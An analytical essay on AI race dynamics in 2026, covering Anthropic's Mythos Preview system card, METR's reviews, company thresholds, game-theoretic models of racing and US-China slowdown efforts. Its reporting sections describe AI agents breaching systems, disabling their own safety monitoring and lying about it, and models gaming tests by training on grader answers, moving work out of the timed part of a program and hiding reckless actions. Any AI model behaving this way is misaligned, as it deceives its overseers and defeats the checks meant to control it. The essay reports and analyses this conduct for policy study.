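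Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card reports that staff thought the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. In the simplest formula that fits this estimate, the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If the power were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. Whether the pace has doubled therefore depends on an estimate that outsiders cannot check.

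Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that they had little help from AI. It called the details "research-sensitive" and did not publish them, but it gave outside reviewers more of them. It also noted that the model's score reflects help from earlier models, so Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors.

METR had already questioned this kind of evidence. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns an earlier report on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer it allowed was "<50% chance", which could mean 49 percent or almost zero. Five employees first gave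 higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic then counted one missing answer as a no.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no sign of automated research. Its most important objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work, which weakens the fourfold estimate too. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

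Some outsiders suspect exaggeration. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who described the talk of self-improving AI as "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". OpenAI warned about the danger in December 2025, before Anthropic did in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were among the signatories of a joint statement, reproduced by the Anthropic co-founder Clark, which described "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to control it. These warnings come from competitors who stand to profit from AI and are not proof, but they show that outside critics are no longer the only people concerned about the threshold.

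Anthropic thinks that in the most likely future, AI does most of the research but people still direct it. The evidence from spring 2026 fits that description, and more capable models have appeared since. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each generation of AI speeds up the next by a growing or a shrinking amount, and no one has yet published a measurement of this.

### Whether any lead has been decisive

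Mythos Preview gave Anthropic something close to a weapon that its rivals lacked. Within weeks, the company and its partners had used it to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. A government with sole access to such a model could have kept the flaws secret and used them to break into many systems. Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that could repair the flaws, and repair soon became the slowest step.

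Even so, the advantage was temporary. By August OpenAI could not rule out that its own Astra model had a Critical hacking ability. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the most capable models were at most a few months ahead of widely available ones. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, had worried about a hypothetical company with a lead of more than a decade.

No company or government is known to have turned a lead in AI into dominance over its rivals. A secret lead might exist, and self-improving AI could still make a future lead last, but so far competitors have caught up, much as they would in a perpetual race.

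### Systems that acted against their makers' wishes

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

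*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes the model as the company's most reliable yet but says that, in rare cases, it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Earlier versions sometimes seemed to conceal this. In one speed test, the model moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. It once ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in the hope of recording a lucky time.

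A system with no hidden plan to take power might cheat on a speed test if its training had rewarded high scores more consistently than honest work. Such cheating is still a failure to match the system's goals to those of its designers, and the same tendency could do far more damage in a system with access to a power grid.

Gradualists can point out that people noticed these failures, repaired the damage and suffered no irreversible harm. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use, and a developer cannot rely on such evidence before releasing a system that might be dangerous.

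How quickly people correct a mistake matters as much as how much harm it does. The Australian government learned of the breach about three months after it happened. If the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, the best agents could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long by the end of that delay. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. People can still correct mistakes, but they have less and less time to correct each one before more capable systems arrive.

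### If AGI has already arrived

The race might already have passed AGI, its supposed finish line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 *Noema* essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, "Artificial general intelligence is already here". It also cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who ask whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answer that "the evidence is clear". OpenAI's president has said the same of GPT-6 Astra.

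Whether today's chatbots count as artificial general intelligence depends on the definition. They are broad enough to meet the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's definition. OpenAI's Charter has a stricter one, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. High employment suggests that chatbots do not yet meet it, though slow adoption could also explain why employment remains high.

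If AGI in the broad sense has arrived, Torres's 2019 warning about building it before solving the control problem needs revising, because nobody has solved that problem and humanity has survived. Anyone who thought in 2019 that AGI had an even chance of causing a disaster within a few years of its arrival should now be less confident in that view.

Suppose that person gave equal weight to two theories, one on which AGI had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster by now and one on which the chance was 5 percent. Since no disaster has happened, the weight on the first theory should fall from 50 to about 34 percent, so one safe crossing is real but not overwhelming evidence against it.

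It is much weaker evidence against Good and Bostrom, who located the danger in machines that greatly surpass people and can improve themselves. A chatbot that knows something about every subject but cannot stop its makers from switching it off does not fit that description. This reply is fair because Good and Bostrom made the distinction long before such chatbots existed. It would become less fair if believers in a threshold moved it each time AI reached a new level without disaster. They could avoid this by saying in advance which abilities they consider dangerous.

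### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have begun to set more than one threshold in their safety policies, as OpenAI did with its High and Critical levels. Anthropic assesses several dangers separately, and its judgements of Mythos Preview show that one model can cross some thresholds but not others. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, says the model lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning needed to design truly new weapons.

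| Danger | What would make it applicable | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned action | Wide access to sensitive systems, with some ability to pursue goals alone and deceive people | Applicable |
| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress | Not applicable |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Substantial help in creating threats that do not yet exist | Not crossed |

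In 2019, people feared a point of no return, and nobody knew where it was. A company's threshold is a warning line set in advance, at a point where the company still expects to be able to respond. Anthropic intends its research threshold to take effect early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme. Progress at twice the usual pace would be alarming but would leave time to act. The second part of the threshold also covers METR's worry about rapid progress without full automation.

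Such lines help only if companies can tell when a model has crossed them. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every automated task that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models lacked dangerous research abilities. In another test, outside researchers gave it an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The problem would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week.

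Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model. In one session, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

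That judgement is harder if progress is gradual, because each model is only a little better than the last, and a company under pressure can find reasons to put the latest one just below the threshold.

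## Whether the competitors can agree to slow down

A company that sets its own warning line can also move it, so people who fear a dangerous threshold want competitors to agree on limits. Whether an agreement would hold depends mainly on what each competitor would do if it were sure the others were keeping it.

### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the hockey game, a player does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, a player races only because it fears the other will. These two examples differ only in the reward for racing alone. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

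A prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma promise to hold back. If B keeps its promise, A gets 10 by keeping its own and 12 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. A therefore races in either case, even if it knows exactly what B will do. The agreement needs a penalty to change this. A penalty of 3 for racing alone would lower that payoff from 12 to 9, and A would then prefer to hold back if B did too.

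In the trust dilemma, A does not want to cheat if B keeps its word, so A only needs enough confidence that B will. If B keeps its word with probability p, A's average payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. In the first game with the penalty added, p would have to be above 50 percent.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

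The numbers in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), but two are swapped here to fit the paper's definition of a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman address governments that want to build superintelligence first because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage. They grant that belief and assume that governments understand the technology and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should not want a race.

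One reason is war. A rival with the same beliefs would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The racing country could avoid this danger in three ways, none of them promising:

- The rival might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win.
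- The country might hide its project, but spies and satellites would probably notice an effort that large.
- The rival might expect to win and so have no need to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Theft makes the problem worse, because the leader loses its lead if the rival can steal the research. But a rival that can't steal it has more reason to attack.

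Control is another problem. A system could overpower every army, including that of the country that built it, and every competing AI only if it improved very quickly, because other countries could copy or stop a system that improved gradually. But quick improvement also makes a system hardest to control, since methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next before anyone had devised new ones.

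Even an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far easier. A country that joined the race to protect democracy might therefore stop being a democracy itself.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and that inspections could be "far from perfect" because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. The conclusion about inspections is the weakest step, because mutual restraint beats a mutual race by the same margin in both tables above, yet the first is a prisoner's dilemma. How confident a player must be that the other will hold back depends more directly on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rose from 2 to 9 in the second table, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the required confidence would rise from 11 to 50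 percent.

In an example from the paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. If the dangers of war and a coup raised the total risk of building to 40 percent, it would need to be only 60 percent sure.

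Defenders of racing can therefore reply that a careful country faces much less danger than Katzke and Futerman suppose. Amodei, whose 2024 call for democracies to seek military superiority they criticise, makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), without mentioning their paper. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. If he is right about the risks, racing alone looks much better than it does in the trust dilemma.

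Another reply is that many officials, including most of the Trump administration according to Dean Ball, do not hold the beliefs that create the trap. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But in practice, the same companies and data centres serve both purposes. The argument also treats each country as a single player, but a president who fully accepted it would still have to restrain several competing companies.

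### Five factors that help companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to companies in 2019. In their model, a company cooperates if it keeps its safety work at an agreed level, which it should do if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A company's payoff is a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. If p is the chance that the other company cooperates, then in a trust dilemma the company should cooperate if p is greater than (d − b) ÷ (a − c + d − b).

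Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table shows how each would help a company for which a = 10, b = 0, c = 9 and d = 1. With these values, the company needs to be 50 percent confident that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

| Factor | Meaning | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company thinks its rival is more likely to cooperate | p rises | Still 50%, but easier to reach |
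| Shared upside | Both gain more by cooperating | a rises to 12 | 25% |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses less | b rises to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A company that cheats a cooperative rival gains less | c falls to 7 | 25% |
| Shared downside | Both do worse if neither cooperates | d falls to 0.5 | 33% |

Customers, courts and regulators can all change these payoffs. A fine for skipping tests lowers c and d, for example, and customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b. Trust can also build on itself, because a company that shows its rivals what it is doing gives them a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation gives it more reason to continue. One suspected breach can start the opposite cycle, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a misunderstanding from ending an agreement.

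Cooperation is also easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But if AI advances very quickly, those rivals may not get the chance. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, since a little cheating could win the lead. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival was an early attempt to reduce the temptation to cheat.

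Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Two older American schemes offer clues to what such cooperation needs. The chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

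### Plans for work with China in 2019

Participants at the nonprofit Foresight Institute's June 2019 meeting in San Francisco looked for ways to start cooperating with China before much was at stake. Duettmann and colleagues describe a session led by Brian Tse, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Tse wanted to begin with AI developers, because researchers share methods and values across borders and could keep talking while their governments quarrelled.

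He proposed four subjects: accidents, misuse, racing, and a commitment to share the benefits of AI widely. Laboratories could form partnerships with one another, companies and universities could set up consortia, and experts could meet as individuals. The Chinese company Baidu had set some precedent by joining the Partnership on AI, an American-based industry group. But few people in China worked full-time on AGI safety, and nothing yet coordinated their work with that of foreigners. Tse proposed an initiative to fill the gap.

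The main obstacle was that the United States was already screening Chinese investments and academic exchanges more strictly, partly because it feared that even well-meant technical exchange could help a rival's armed forces. Tse's plan would have built trust, but it would not have protected a laboratory that slowed down while others did not.

In another session, Pindar Wong led a discussion of a technical aid called "Proof of Training". AI chips would issue digital tokens as evidence of the training they had done. A sudden jump in one country's tokens would warn others that it might be pulling ahead, and governments could then try to calm the situation or arrange a pause.

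### The companies' calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had written that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace (both quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The positions are compatible, since both imply that somebody has to coordinate the companies.

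By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They had not promised to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that Altman had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

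On 12 September Amodei went further and said, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

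He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He did not ask them to stop training models. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn much from today's models, and an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal is close to building a capable system and then staying at that level for a while.

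His plan had three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
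3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Competitors answered the Anthropic chief's call for a slowdown within hours. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* quotes Musk, the owner of xAI, as writing "Dario is right". Altman also agreed, promised similar outside oversight, and said he would have "more to share soon". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such agreement is rare among these companies, but the replies from Altman and Musk included no speed limit, date or penalty.

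By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In his second essay, Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would apply to everyone, so a careful company would not have to act alone.

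Amodei also described a way to spread precautions without any agreement. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives companies a small incentive to be careful, because carelessness makes it harder to recruit. However, this is Amodei's own account, and a company could lose a few recruits and still gain a great deal from a lead in self-improving AI.

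### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump was unsympathetic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent's main objection was that the United States had to stay ahead.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei says it encouraged steps similar to his first one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both descriptions can be accurate, because an audit can improve a company's safety work without slowing its research.

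Beijing rejected the companies' calls too, and Chinese objections were mostly about motives. The *Global Times* article linked American calls for a slowdown to a policy of containing China, and this suspicion had some basis. Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety but also wants the United States to keep its export controls. A Chinese official could read this as a request that China slow down and accept a permanent disadvantage.

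### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and China still held a dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When Xi visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, played down the result, saying there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

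Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump afterwards announced joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed superintelligence, without defining the term. Trump still rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

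Trump and Xi agreed most clearly that people should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. A general who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in charge, so the promise means little until the two governments define what being in charge requires. The promise also doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

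A broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from 9 November, ten days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that slowed down because of the declaration would have had no assurance that Google or Meta would do the same.

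### What inspectors would have to see

To check an agreement to slow down, each side would need to know where the other's AI chips were and what they were being used for. It would also need to know what the other's unreleased models could do, and how much those models were helping to build their successors. Satellites can find large data centres, and Katzke and Futerman suggest adding auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips. Together, these methods might catch violations that any one of them would miss.

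Inspection can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a check thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. For example, an inspector looking for a forbidden training run might learn how an army plans its air defences. The problem is worst when a technology is used throughout the economy and its civilian and military uses look alike.

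Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general has both of these features, so they don't expect a treaty to cover all of it. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to control because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on a system that didn't exist. They also suggest keeping military computing and large training projects in separate buildings, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other.

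Events since 2024 have weakened this argument. Companies now sell their most advanced models to businesses and also use them to design the next ones, so work towards superintelligence can look much like ordinary product development. The projects also may not need to be unusually large. Katzke and Futerman warned in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

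In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

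If a treaty had required inspections only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a data centre with 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would have taken about 96 days to reach that limit. Inspectors could probably have found such a site, but if Kaplan's account is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the limit. If better algorithms then cut the computing needed to a fifth each year, a developer could get the same result in the same time with 6,000 chips after one year and 1,200 after two. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would soon have to check many harmless projects.

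The 2019 idea of counting training tokens has the same weakness, because a breakthrough in algorithms might produce no jump in tokens. Limits on computing would still have some effect. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for experiments as well as for final training runs, so a cap on a country's total supply of chips would slow progress more reliably than a cap on any single run. It would also restrict hospitals and banks that use AI.

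The alternative is to limit what models can do. Inspectors would then need agreed tests and access to unreleased models. Amodei's evaluators could do this work within American companies. It is much harder to imagine China admitting American evaluators to its best laboratories, or the United States admitting Chinese ones. The planned hotline requires less access, but it works only if a country that has had an accident chooses to report it.

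The faster AI is improving, the better the inspections must be. If inspectors take six months to discover a breach, the cheater gains a six-month lead. In a perpetual race, the other side can catch up. But if AI is improving itself rapidly, six months might be enough to make the lead permanent, and even governments in a trust dilemma would want near certainty before they slowed down.

### How the efforts of 2026 score

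| Factor | Among American companies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Better: evaluators are working inside Anthropic, and Altman promised similar access | Slightly better: the two governments have a dialogue and plan a hotline, but no inspections |
| Shared upside | Better: rival leaders agree that more time would make AI safer | Mixed: Xi wants cooperation on safety, but Trump rejects global rules |
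| Low exposure | Little change: nothing protects a company that slows down first | Little change: neither country could tell whether the other had also slowed down |
| Low advantage | Little change: the White House accord is voluntary | Little change: there is no penalty for racing ahead |
| Shared downside | Better understood since the Hugging Face break-in | Partly understood: *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival, but Trump calls such fears exaggerated |

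Most of the progress came from changes in what competitors believed about AI and about one another. Such changes can be enough to produce an agreement in a trust dilemma, but not when a company would rather race while its rivals hold back. A large lead in self-improving AI would tempt many companies to do that.

American export controls make slowing down safer for the United States, because China would take longer to catch up, but riskier for China, which already has fewer chips. They also damage trust between the two countries. The United States tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting.

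A law that covered every American company would do more than another joint statement. A company would risk less by slowing down, since its American competitors would have to do the same, and penalties would reduce what it could gain by cheating. The American nuclear industry's experience also suggests that self-regulation works better when a regulator backs it.

Such a law could provide only limited extra time. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind, American companies could all delay by three months and still be ahead. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than China's apparent lag, so American companies would lose their lead unless China also slowed down or export controls greatly widened the gap.
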